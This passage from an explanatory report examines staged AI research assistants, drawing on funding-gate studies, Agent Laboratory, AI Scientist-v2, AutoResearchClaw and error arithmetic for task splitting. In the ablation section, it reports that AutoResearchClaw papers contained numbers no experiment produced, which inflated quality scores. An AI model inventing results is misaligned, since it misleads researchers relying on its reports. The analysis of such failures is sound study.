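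HHMI chooses people who are already outstanding, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 HHMI scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on NIH grants. They estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors including their highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They then dropped 4 HHMI scientists who had no real counterpart among the prize winners and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of appointment, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners.

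They preferred a comparison that weighted each prize winner by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* was the winner's estimated chance of appointment. A 60% chance gave a weight of 1.5, and a 10% chance gave a weight of 0.11. This weighting made the comparison group resemble the HHMI scientists. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes the effect of any constant difference in talent.

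By this estimate, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as you would expect if they were taking more risks. The two groups' output was similar for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five, so a comparison at the end of a typical NIH grant would have shown no benefit from the freedom.

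The method can't rule out that HHMI's judges are good at spotting people who are about to do something new. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they didn't publish more per dollar. Their laboratories may also have attracted talented students. Even if the programme caused the difference, it combined long funding, freedom, a lenient first review and detailed feedback, so nobody can say how much was due to the absence of fixed deliverables. These were also elite scientists, who may make better use of freedom than most.

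HHMI did have gates, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's output predicted the decision only at the second review. The study therefore supports late, forgiving gates rather than no gates.

### Why an early gate favours the familiar method

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, explains with a simple model why early penalties could have this effect. A scientist works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. An old method succeeds with a known probability *p₁*. A new method has an unknown probability *p₂*. At first she expects it to do worse than the old one, but a single success would make it look better. She can use the old method twice, or she can explore, which means trying the new method and going back to the old one if it fails. Exploring gives more successes on average if

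*E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(E[p₂|S] − p₁) / (1 + E[p₂|S] − p₁)*

where *E[p₂]* is the new method's expected chance of success at the start and *E[p₂|S]* is its expected chance after one success. The fraction is how much it's worth giving up in the first period to find out whether the new method works.

Suppose the old method works half the time, and the new method is equally likely to work 80% of the time or never. The new method's first trial then has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, the method must be the kind that works 80% of the time, so its chance of success in the second period is 80%. The right-hand side of the formula is about 0.385, which is less than 0.4, so exploring is worthwhile.

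Now suppose the funder adds a gate that ends every project that fails in the first period. For 100 scientists making each choice, the expected results are:

| | Successes in period 1 | Successes in period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method, no gate | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Explore, no gate | 40 | 32 + 30 = 62 | 102 |
| Old method, gate | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Explore, gate | 40 | 32 | 72 |

Without the gate, the 60 explorers who fail go back to the old method, and 30 of them succeed with it. The gate removes that second chance. It reduces successes for both choices, but more for exploring, so a scientist who wants as many successes as possible should now stick with the old method. For exploring to be worthwhile, the new method's first trial would need a success rate of about 0.417, compared with 0.385 without the gate.

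In Manso's full model, the scientist can also shirk, and the funder sees only her results. Paying for success in the first period then encourages her to use the old method, which is more likely to succeed early. The cheapest contract that gets her to explore pays nothing for an early success and rewards success in the second period. Sometimes it also pays for an early failure. If the funder can only promise payment one period at a time, and the new method takes enough extra effort, no set of payments will get her to explore. But the threat of dismissal also discourages shirking, so Manso concludes that it can help or hinder exploration, depending on whether shirking or sticking to the old method is the bigger problem.

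*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas with people running a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that worked fairly well in the business district. The best location was near the school, but it needed a very different recipe. Among people paid a share of the profits from every round, 40% ended up at the school. Among those paid a share of only the last ten rounds' profits, who could fail early without losing pay, 80% did.

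Another group had the second kind of contract plus a gate, which ended the game after ten rounds if profits were below a threshold. Only 45% of those who passed the gate finished at the school. In the first ten rounds, players in this group chose a new location 47% of the time, compared with 82% without the gate. Paying players who failed the gate brought the success rate back up to 65%. Ederer and Manso set the threshold low enough that players could reach it with the old recipe, and they note that the result depends on this. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had the opposite effect.

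### What carries over to an AI assistant

The argument that milestones reduce delay is weak even for people, and it hardly applies to an AI assistant, which starts work as soon as it gets a request. An assistant may stop too early, though, and checking its work against a list of required results could reveal what is missing without any deadlines.

Coordination is a better reason for set milestones. If one agent runs an experiment and another analyses it, the second needs to know what it will receive, just as the departments designing a battleship did. None of the experiments above measured this benefit, because their participants worked alone.

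The harm to exploration applies only partly to AI assistants. Manso's scientist avoids the new method because she cares about her pay and her job. An assistant might also avoid new methods if its developer trained it with rewards for passing each gate, since familiar methods would earn those rewards more reliably. But the explorers in the table lose 30 successes regardless of anyone's motives, and a scaffold that ends a run after one failed experiment would lose them too. The gate also lets through 50 of the old-method projects and only 40 of the new-method ones, although those 40 have much better prospects.

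However, a failed run is a much smaller loss than a closed laboratory. The assistant still gets a second chance if the scaffold sends it back to try another method and there is money left for computing. The developer can also have the early gates check whether an experiment was sound and informative, so that a well-run experiment passes even if it fails. HHMI's first review was somewhat similar, since reviewers cared more about whether scientists had taken on new and uncertain projects than about what they had achieved so far.

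## How is a staged research assistant built?

A failed experiment can end a run or lead to another attempt, depending on how the developer connected the stages in the scaffold.

### A chain of functions

One can write a pipeline as a chain of functions, each of which takes some inputs and returns an output. *Structure Liberates* gives the standard version, with four stages:

- *P* = plan(*C*)
- *E* = experiment(*C*, *P*)
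- *A* = analyse(*C*, *P*, *E*)
- *O* = write(*C*, *P*, *E*, *A*)

*C* is the material the run starts with, such as earlier papers and code. For the question about the forgetful network, *P* might be "train on ten tasks in turn and record accuracy on the first task". *E* would then be the recorded accuracies, *A* would be a verdict on the hypothesis, and *O* would be the report.

Each stage receives the outputs of all earlier stages, so the writing stage can compare the verdict with the original plan. Later outputs don't affect earlier ones, so *P* can't change once the experiment has begun, whatever *E* turns out to be. A developer who wants a surprising result to alter the plan has to run some of the stages in a loop.

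Passing everything forward also adds a lot of reading in a long pipeline. With *n* stages, the later ones read earlier outputs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 times in total, which is 6 for four stages and 253 for 23. A developer can reduce this by specifying exactly what each stage needs. The assistant in *AutoResearchClaw* has a contract for every stage, which lists the fields it must receive and return, the acceptance criteria and the error codes. Its hypothesis stage, for example, must return two to four hypotheses, each with a measurable prediction, a condition under which it would fail, and the baselines to compare it with. Error codes from this stage begin with E-HYPO, so the program running the pipeline can identify where an error occurred.

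Contracts make stages replaceable, since the next stage doesn't depend on how its input was produced. *Structure Liberates* uses this to replace the short plan *P* with a much longer one from a specially trained model while leaving the other three stages unchanged. A coding agent produced better code and papers from these plans than from the source papers alone, though the test covered only five sets of papers and a language model did the scoring.

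Most of these pipelines also save a checkpoint, a copy of the work so far, at the end of each stage. If the computer crashes during the experiment, the run can restart from the last checkpoint without repeating the literature search. Checkpoints also make returning to an earlier stage less work, but the assistant still has to redo more than that one stage. If the hypothesis changes, for example, the assistant also has to redo the experiment plan, code and results because they no longer fit it.

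### Agent Laboratory: a team with job titles

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system that handled research from reading to a finished report. The user supplied the idea, and agents with academic job titles carried it out in three phases.

| Phase | Subtask | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Search for papers and select them | A set number of papers |
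| Experimentation | Plan the study | A plan that the "PhD student" and "postdoc" agree on |
| | Prepare the data | Code that compiles |
| | Run experiments | The best-scoring program |
| | Interpret the results | An agreed interpretation |
| Report writing | Draft, review and revise | A report that the "PhD student" accepts |

The agents talked to each other within a subtask until one of them ended the subtask by issuing a command. For instance, when the postdoc agent issued the "plan" command, the attached text became the instructions for the subtasks that followed.

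The experiments ran in their own loop. The system took one of its best programs so far, edited some lines or rewrote the whole file, and ran the result. If the program crashed, the system had three tries to repair it. If it ran, a language model scored it from 0 to 1, and the system added it to the best programs if the score was high enough. The model then wrote a note on how to do better next time.

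That score measured how closely the code and its output followed the plan. This keeps an agent on task, but it also penalises useful departures from the plan. If the plan for the forgetful network mentioned only accuracy on the first task, a program that replaced the output layer to look for hidden knowledge would probably score lower than one that plotted the same zero accuracies more clearly.

Agent Laboratory could return to earlier stages after writing its report. Three automated reviewers graded the report, and the PhD student agent then either accepted it or went back to planning, experiments or interpretation. In an earlier test on 500 conference submissions, automated reviewing of this kind had been right about acceptance 65% of the time, against 66% for human reviewers. But on 15 papers from Agent Laboratory itself, the automated reviewers gave an average of 6.1 out of 10, while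 ten human PhD students gave 3.8. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, whose criteria they were using, averaged about 5.9. The automated scores therefore gave little reason to go back and improve a typical paper.

These numbers come from models that are long out of date, but the weakness in the design could easily persist in newer models, because a path back to an earlier stage helps only if the decision to use it is sound.

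### AI Scientist-v2: a search inside each stage

Yamada and colleagues found that their first AI Scientist was short-sighted in its experiments. It worked linearly, building each version of the code on the one before. In the second AI Scientist, an "experiment manager" takes the work through four stages, and the system explores a tree of possible experiments within each stage.

| Stage | Work | Ends when |
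|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Build a minimal prototype | The prototype runs |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training settles down and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| Ablation studies | Remove parts of the method to see which ones matter | The computing budget runs out |

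Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its code, plan, measurements, graphs and any error message. The search repeats the following steps:

1. The system picks several nodes to extend. With a set probability it picks a broken one to repair, and otherwise it picks the most promising working one, as judged by a language model.
2. For each of these, the model writes a new plan and new code.
3. All the new experiments run at the same time.
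4. An experiment that crashes counts as "buggy". If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the graphs, and a missing legend or misleading plot also makes the node buggy.

At the end of a stage, a language model picks the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree. The system also reruns the chosen experiment with different random seeds to report an average and a spread.

So the search branches widely within a stage, but only one branch continues to the next. This reduces computing and suits a project that aims to make something work better. It suits the forgetting question less well, because the model selects the branch partly on performance. It might choose a prototype that forgets very little, which would leave hardly any forgetting to explain in the later stages.

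Yamada and colleagues describe their structure as looser than the fine-grained workflows of some other agents. This description is fair because the developers decide only the purpose and order of the four stages and leave the individual experiments to the model.

In 2025, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. People had picked three ideas out of about forty and chosen the best of several complete papers for each, so this isn't a success rate of one in three. When the team checked the successful paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. Code with this fault runs without errors, trains smoothly and draws readable graphs, so it passes every check in the table and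 list above.

### AutoResearchClaw: 23 stages and two loops

*AutoResearchClaw* divides the work much more finely.

| Stages | Work | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Scoping | A goal and a list of sub-questions |
| 3–6 | Literature | A search plan, candidate papers, a shortlist, notes |
| 7–8 | Synthesis | Gaps in the literature, hypotheses |
| 9–11 | Experiment design | A plan, code, estimates of time and computing |
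| 12–13 | Execution | Measurements, improved code |
| 14–15 | Analysis | Verdicts on the hypotheses, a decision on what to do next |
| 16–19 | Writing | An outline, a draft, reviews, a revision |
| 20–23 | Finalisation | A quality report, lessons, the exported paper, checked citations |

The decision at stage 15 has three possible outcomes. PROCEED means that the evidence supports the hypothesis, and the assistant starts writing. REFINE means that the results are weak but the direction is sound, so it adjusts the experiment and tries again. PIVOT means that the approach is fundamentally flawed, and it returns to the hypothesis stage with the failure as new evidence. In simplified form, the whole run looks like this:

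```
load lessons from earlier runs
scope the topic; search and screen the literature
rounds = 0
repeat
    debate and write hypotheses
    design the experiment; write and check the code
    runs = 0
    repeat
        run the experiment, repairing the code if it fails
        debate the results
        decision = PROCEED, REFINE or PIVOT
        runs = runs + 1
    until decision is not REFINE, or runs = 10
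    rounds = rounds + 1
until decision is not PIVOT, or rounds = 2
draft, review and revise the paper
check the numbers and citations
save lessons for later runs
```

The assistant gets at most two rounds of hypotheses. If the second round also ends in PIVOT, the outer loop stops and the assistant moves on to writing, as it does after ten runs that all end in REFINE. The drafting stage does not start without any usable measurements, but it can turn weak ones into a paper.

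PIVOT partly solves the problem of handling surprises in fixed stages. The outer loop includes experiment design, so the assistant can choose a new measurement for a new hypothesis. But the loop doesn't repeat the literature search, so the assistant has to form the new hypothesis from the papers it found for the old one.

The forgetting experiment also might not trigger a PIVOT. Accuracy on the first task fell to zero, as the hypothesis predicted, and the rule above calls for PROCEED in that case. The debate just before the decision might prevent a PROCEED. In that debate, an "optimist" looks for strong findings, a "skeptic" looks for other explanations, and a "methodologist" checks whether the experiment is reproducible. A similar trio debates the hypotheses at an earlier stage.

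Alongside the stages, the system keeps a register of every number the experiments produced, which the writing agent can read but not change. If a number in the abstract or results section isn't in the register, the system rejects the paper. This check catches invented numbers but not useless ones. In one run, a set of meaningless zeros passed because the experiment had produced them.

The other mechanism carries lessons from one run to the next. Each lesson has a severity *s* between 0 and 1, and its weight after time *Δt* is

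*w = s · exp(−ln 2 · Δt / T)*

where *T* is a half-life, normally 30 days. A lesson with severity 0.8 therefore has a weight of 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two. With no fading at all, the store began to give contradictory advice after about 15 runs.

For all its loops, this is still fixed staging, since no result can add a twenty-fourth stage.

### How well it did against two other systems

*AutoResearchClaw* compares its system on 25 topics with AI Scientist-v2 and AIDE, a program that searches through versions of machine-learning code for the best-scoring one. All three used GPT-5.3-codex and had the same time limit for each experiment. The analysis of results counts for half of the overall score, and writing the code and running it count for a quarter each.

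| Score | AutoResearchClaw with human help | AutoResearchClaw alone | AIDE | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.648 | 0.596 | 0.511 | 0.419 |
| Writing the code | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.958 | 0.712 |
| Running it | 0.578 | 0.562 | 0.415 | 0.442 |
| Analysing the results | 0.523 | 0.442 | 0.336 | 0.261 |

The paper's headline figure is a 54.7% improvement over AI Scientist-v2, but only the paper's system had human help in that comparison. The help was scripted advice, with no live researcher involved. Without it, the system improves on AI Scientist-v2 by 42% and on AIDE by 17%, which are still sizeable differences for systems built on the same model.

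However, these results come from small comparisons of known methods, such as three ways of scaling data, that run in under ten minutes on one processor core. Each topic comes with a question, methods and a measure of success, so none is open-ended research. Two AI agents did the grading. Their scores for individual items differed from each other and from human experts' scores by less than 0.10 on average, but the experts graded only a subset.

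AutoResearchClaw's developers also designed the test, and its criteria for a good result are similar to the system's own. Graders award much of the analysis score for giving an explicit verdict on each hypothesis, which AutoResearchClaw's instructions for stage 14 require. Explicit verdicts are useful in a research report, but a rival system that discussed the same evidence in another form could lose marks.

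The results for the other two systems are also odd. AI Scientist-v2 took its search method from AIDE and added research stages, but AIDE scored higher. AI Scientist-v2 also failed to produce valid results on six of the 25 topics. *AutoResearchClaw* attributes this to "single-attempt execution without recovery", which is hard to reconcile with Yamada and colleagues' description of a system that identifies broken experiments and repairs them. Perhaps the repairs didn't work with the newer model, or the time limit left no room for them. Either way, the low score is only weak evidence that 23 stages work better than four.

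### What the ablation removed

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system performs without it. AutoResearchClaw reports an ablation on ten topics, run without human help. Each version ran three times per topic, and the best result counted.

| Version | Papers completed | Mean quality (1–10) | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 5.62 | 3 of 10 |
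| No debate | 10 of 10 | 4.25 | 1 of 10 |
| No repair of failed experiments | 6 of 10 | 4.83 | 1 of 6 |
| No lessons from earlier runs | 9 of 10 | 5.14 | 2 of 10 |
| No checking of numbers | 10 of 10 | 5.48 | 5 of 10 |
| No debate and no repair | 4 of 10 | 3.47 | 0 of 4 |

Debate made the most difference to quality, and repair made the most difference to completion. Without number checking, more papers reached the pass mark, but invented numbers had raised some of the scores. When people inspected the five papers that passed, they found that three contained numbers no experiment had produced.

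*AutoResearchClaw* concludes that the parts strengthen each other, because removing debate and repair together did more damage than removing each separately would suggest. This holds for completion but not for quality. Removing both reduced the number of completed papers by six, while the separate losses add up to four, a difference of only two papers across ten topics. Quality fell by 1.37 points without debate, 0.79 without repair, and 2.15 without both, which is almost exactly the sum of the separate losses (2.16).

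Keeping the best of three runs also flatters every version. In a separate test, single runs of the unaided system averaged only 4.03.

The developers never removed the staging. Every version in the table works through the same 23-stage pipeline, so the ablation shows only that debate, repair and checking are useful within that pipeline. They might be just as useful in an agent that chooses its own steps.

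### How large should a stage be?

The developers settled on 23 stages by trial and error. An early prototype had 12, and some of these gave the model too much to do at once. A single stage might include searching the literature, screening the papers and extracting the findings. The results were poor, and later stages built on them. In prototypes with 30 or more stages, the model spent too much of its effort rebuilding its understanding of the project at the start of every stage.

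If a stage does several jobs, nobody checks the shortlist of papers before the model starts extracting findings from it. If each job has its own stage, there are more checks but also more handoffs. The best stage size should be somewhere in between and depend on the model, since one that can reliably search, screen and extract in one go doesn't need three stages.

However, *AutoResearchClaw* gives no scores for the shorter and longer versions. The developers may also have improved the prompts and tools while changing the number of stages, so stage size may not explain all of the improvement. Their account is useful, but it describes their experience building the system rather than an experiment.

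### Are three subtasks enough for discovery?

*MOOSE-Chem* (2024), which describes a system for proposing chemistry hypotheses, argues that discovery needs only three subtasks: finding inspirations, combining them into hypotheses, and ranking the hypotheses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *ResearchBench*, which tests language models on the same three subtasks using 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines. They call the subtasks "sufficient", meaning that a system that did all three perfectly would also be perfect at discovery.

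The argument starts from the assumption that most hypotheses combine a research background *b* with a few inspirations *i₁* to *iₖ*, which are pieces of knowledge from elsewhere:

*h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)*

Their example is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The background was a network of simple units in layers, and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus. If hypotheses come about in this way, a system can build one up step by step, starting from no hypothesis at all:

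*P(h | b) ≈ ∏ⱼ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) · P(hⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, iⱼ)*

*I* is the whole scientific literature, and *j* runs from 1 to *k*. The first factor is the probability of picking the right inspiration, given the background and the hypothesis so far. The second is the probability of combining all three correctly. Suppose a hypothesis needs two inspirations. The system has a 50% chance of finding the first and an 80% chance of using it correctly, and the chances for the second are 40% and 90%. The chance of arriving at the hypothesis is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144. Because the same procedure also produces many worse hypotheses, the system has to rank all its hypotheses at the end.

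The formula is approximate. It considers only one route to an idea, although several sets of inspirations might lead to the same one, and it assumes that the latest hypothesis contains everything worth remembering from the earlier steps. These simplifications do little harm, but the assumption about where hypotheses come from is a problem.

To support it, Liu and colleagues cite research on creativity and their own discussions with scientists. They also had a language model extract the background, inspirations and hypothesis from each paper, and asked five PhD students to check 62 of the results. The students found no major error in 91.9% of them, and no error at all in 82.3%. This shows that one can describe published hypotheses as combinations of earlier work. But scientists tidy up the account of how their ideas arose when they write a paper, and the model looked for inspirations only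 among the works that each paper cited. If a hypothesis came from an odd result in the laboratory, the model would still describe it as a combination of cited papers.

Such hypotheses aren't rare. In the laboratory meetings Dunbar recorded, most unexpected findings led to new hypotheses. The finding that prompted the new idea about autoimmune disease wasn't in the literature *I*, because the postdoctoral researcher had only just made it.

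"Perfect ranking" is also a strong assumption. "Later training erased the knowledge" and "later training made the knowledge unreachable" both combine background and inspiration sensibly. Ranking them correctly requires knowing which is true, and Trivedi and Melwani had to run an experiment to find out. If ranking includes such experiments, the third subtask contains most of research. If it only means choosing the more promising idea, the three subtasks are sufficient for proposing hypotheses but not for discovering anything.

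Sufficiency applies only to systems that make no mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave models 75 candidate papers and asked them to pick out the inspirations. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models they tried, included a given true inspiration among its top three choices 45.7% of the time. Guessing would achieve 4%, and newer models would presumably do better than GPT-4o. But if a hypothesis needs two inspirations and the chances of finding each are independent, GPT-4o would find both only about 21% of the time.

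### Do the cuts follow natural boundaries?

Surveys of AI research tools list different stages of research, which suggests that research may not divide naturally into one set of stages. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists eight stages, while *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) lists six. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, by the mathematician Liu (2026), also lists six, but they differ from those in *A Survey of AI Scientists*.

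| Source | Stages |
|---|---|
| *Structure Liberates* | Planning, experiment, analysis, writing |
| Tie and colleagues | Literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing, paper generation |
| Kong and colleagues | Idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, tables and figures, paper writing, peer review, rebuttal and revision, dissemination |
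| Liu | Discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication, application |

In all four lists, having an idea comes before testing or developing it, and telling other people about it comes later. The lists otherwise differ, even in their order. Tie and colleagues put reading before ideas, while Kong and colleagues do the reverse. Analysis is its own stage in one list, part of "coding and experiments" in another, and not listed separately in a third. Tie and colleagues split writing into two stages. Kong and colleagues, who give tables and figures their own stage, also compare their list with those of other surveys, one of which has four parts and another five.

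Some of this disagreement is harmless. These surveys classify tools, and many of those tools make figures and posters. Kong and colleagues also warn that research isn't strictly linear, since a reviewer's criticism can send researchers back to the laboratory. Liu's list differs mostly because mathematics differs from other fields. A mathematician can check a proof and still not understand why it works, so the list makes understanding a separate stage.

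Still, the lists don't help a developer much in deciding where one stage should end and the next begin. AutoResearchClaw's developers seem to have decided based on where the model failed and what they wanted to check. Eight of their 23 stages come after the decision to proceed and deal with producing the paper, while only one produces hypotheses. This division makes more sense as a response to language models inventing numbers and citations than as a picture of how scientists divide their effort.

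Stages of this kind may become unnecessary as models improve. Liu, who has helped build several agents for mathematics, observes that this tends to happen to the parts of a scaffold that make up for a model's weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues redesigned one of these agents for stronger models, they removed several such parts. Parts that manage the context are more likely to remain necessary, because some tasks will always be longer than the context window.

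Liu also recommends copying the way human experts work, which is the usual argument for fixed stages. But Rethlas, one of the agents based on this principle, has no fixed order of work. At each step it assesses its progress and picks the skill that seems most useful from a written collection, such as constructing a toy example, looking for a counterexample or working out why earlier attempts failed.

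## When does splitting a task prevent errors, and when does it add them?

AutoResearchClaw's developers settled on 23 stages after having trouble with both 12 and 30. A short calculation shows why an intermediate number of stages can work best, and what raises or lowers that number.

### The basic arithmetic

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the assistant gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

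If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Splitting it into four stages of five steps doesn't improve this, because each stage succeeds 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, of the time, and 0.774⁴ is also 36%. Splitting lowers the success rate slightly when handoffs between stages lose information. If each handoff preserves what the next stage needs 97% of the time, the four-stage task, with three handoffs, succeeds 33% of the time. With twenty stages and 19 handoffs, it succeeds 20% of the time.

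Splitting starts to pay when a check follows each stage. Let *s* be the chance that a stage succeeds on the first attempt and *d* the share of failures that the check catches. If it catches one, the assistant tries the stage once more, and nobody checks the second attempt. The stage then succeeds with probability

*s + (1 − s)ds*

The first term is the chance that a stage succeeds on the first try. The second is the chance that the stage fails (1 − *s*), the check catches the failure (*d*), and the retry works (*s*). With *d* at 80%, a five-step stage succeeds 0.774 + 0.226 × 0.8 × 0.774 = 0.914 of the time. Four such stages all succeed 70% of the time, and the three handoffs between them reduce that to 64%.

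| Stages | Each stage succeeds | All stages succeed | All handoffs succeed | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 100% | 54% |
| 2 | 79% | 63% | 97% | 61% |
| 4 | 91% | 70% | 91% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 76% | 76% | 58% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% | 56% | 44% |

With a single stage, the only check comes at the end, so a retry has to get all 20 steps right, whereas with four stages it repeats only five. Adding stages keeps improving the work within them, but beyond about four, the extra handoffs add more errors than the extra checks remove. Twenty stages would beat four only if each handoff preserved what was needed at least 99.3% of the time.

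A better model could help more than any of these divisions. At 99% accuracy per step, the undivided task succeeds 82% of the time without any checks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to show that small gains in accuracy per step let a model complete much longer tasks. The number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. That is about 14 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

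### False alarms and shared mistakes

The formula assumes that the check never rejects good work. If it wrongly rejects a share *f* of good stages, the assistant throws away a correct result and may replace it with a wrong one. The stage's chance of success becomes

*s + (1 − s)(d − f)s*

so only the difference between *d* and *f* matters. A strict gate that rejects 80% of bad work and 80% of good work is no better than having no gate.

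The formula also assumes that the check doesn't make the same mistakes as the work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a more general version, in which the check's catch rate falls in proportion to the share of failures whose cause also affects the check. Suppose the same model does both, and half of its failures come from a misunderstanding that it repeats when checking. A check that would otherwise catch 80% of failures then catches 40%. The retry may also be more likely to fail, since a stage that has failed once is probably hard for the model.

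| Change to the example | 1 stage | 4 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% | 44% |
| No checks | 36% | 33% | 20% |
| Handoffs lose nothing | 54% | 70% | 79% |
| Check also rejects 20% of good work | 50% | 54% | 36% |
| Check catches only 40% of failures | 45% | 46% | 30% |
| Check catches only 40%, and a retry is half as likely to succeed as a first attempt | 40% | 39% | 25% |

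In the last row, four stages do slightly worse than one. Step accuracy and handoff quality are unchanged, so shared mistakes alone have removed the benefit of splitting.

### When long contexts cause errors

Splitting can help without any checks in one way, by keeping the context for each step shorter. In the example, every step has the same 95% chance of success, but a language model may do worse as its context fills up.

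Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very simple task. In each turn, the model looked up a given word's number in a list and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn and got worse as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more mistakes to the record, which suggests that earlier errors make later ones more likely. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect of earlier errors, so it probably matters less for current research assistants than it did for the models in that test.

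A new agent that starts from a short note has a nearly empty context and doesn't see its predecessor's mistakes, apart from any that got into the note. Anchan and Sen measured whether this outweighs the drawbacks of the handoff. Agents had to track an account balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so the agent had to remember the amounts. One system used a single agent throughout. The other started a new agent after every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous agent. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and neither had any checks.

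| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent got 2.7% of its steps wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and about 71% wrong when it was over 36,000. A handoff preserved what was needed about 96% of the time, close to the 97% in the worked example. The 96% is a rough estimate, since the data are consistent with a loss anywhere from zero to about 16%.

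Anchan and Sen also derive how many steps each agent should take before handing over:

*m* = √(2*h* / *λk*)

Here *h* is the loss at each handoff, *k* is the number of tokens each step adds, and *λ* is how much each additional token raises the rate of error. Stages should be longer when more is lost at each handoff, and shorter when the model deteriorates quickly. For the account task, the formula gives 4.8 steps, and the researchers had chosen five before they measured anything. If a model doesn't deteriorate at all, *λ* is zero and one agent should do everything. Stages that exist only to keep the context short will therefore become less useful as models get better at handling long contexts.

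The task suited handoffs in one respect, because Anchan and Sen knew that no transaction referred back more than twelve steps. They could therefore tell each agent exactly what to put in its note: the balance, the open holds and the last twelve amounts. Nobody can write such a list for research into why a neural network forgets, because nobody knows in advance which details from the reading will matter during the analysis.

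### What a handoff can lose or pass on

Agents also misunderstand what other agents ask of them. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed 1,012 records of agents working together and estimated that about one set of instructions in sixteen led to work that did not do what was intended. If handoffs in the worked example failed that often, four stages would succeed 58% of the time and twenty only 24%, compared with 54% for a single stage. The estimate rests mainly on two of the five systems in the data, because the number of handoffs hardly varied in the other three.

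He argues that splitting can't increase the amount of information that reaches the final answer, because each additional summary can only lose some. In records of research agents, when a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it 57% of the time. This figure probably overstates the loss, since some results should be ignored. But he also points out that when a temporary agent reads forty papers and gets confused by one of them, the confusion disappears with that agent unless it gets into the report. The main agent's context stays clean, but it contains less information.

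A mistake that gets into the report can do more damage in a finely divided system. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, had a language model work out the value-added tax on 40 invented invoices, a task with five parts, such as classifying the goods and finding the right country's rate. Santos kept the parts, tools and checks the same and changed only how many workers shared them. A single worker was right 72% of the time, five workers with one part each 77%, and two arrangements in between 83% each.

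This fits the pattern in the first table, but the evidence is weak. The lead over five workers did not meet the standard Santos had set beforehand. When Santos gave a single agent as many tokens as one of the middle arrangements used, the agent came within 6.5 percentage points of that arrangement, a difference that chance could explain.

Santos then planted one false record in the middle of the work. It had the right format, so it passed the automatic checks. Accuracy fell in every arrangement, and fell most where the work was most finely divided. A worker who sees the whole case might notice that a record doesn't fit the invoice, but a worker who receives only the record has no invoice to compare it with.

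### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task as far as it can go. Using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, correctly making all 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1) in the shortest solution. Even a model that got 99.9% of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes over that many moves, so it would have practically no chance of solving the puzzle unaided.

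MAKER gives each move to a separate agent. The agent sees the rules, the previous move and the present position of the discs, and answers with the next move and the position that results. The system puts the same question to the model several times, until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the right one wins with probability

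*1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)*

If *p* is 99.9% and an answer needs the three-vote lead that Meyerson and colleagues used, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99.9%.

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 95% accuracy per step, a 90% chance of finishing the whole task without an error requires the following:

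| Steps in the task | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2 votes |
| 1,000 | 4 votes |
| 1,000,000 | 6 votes |
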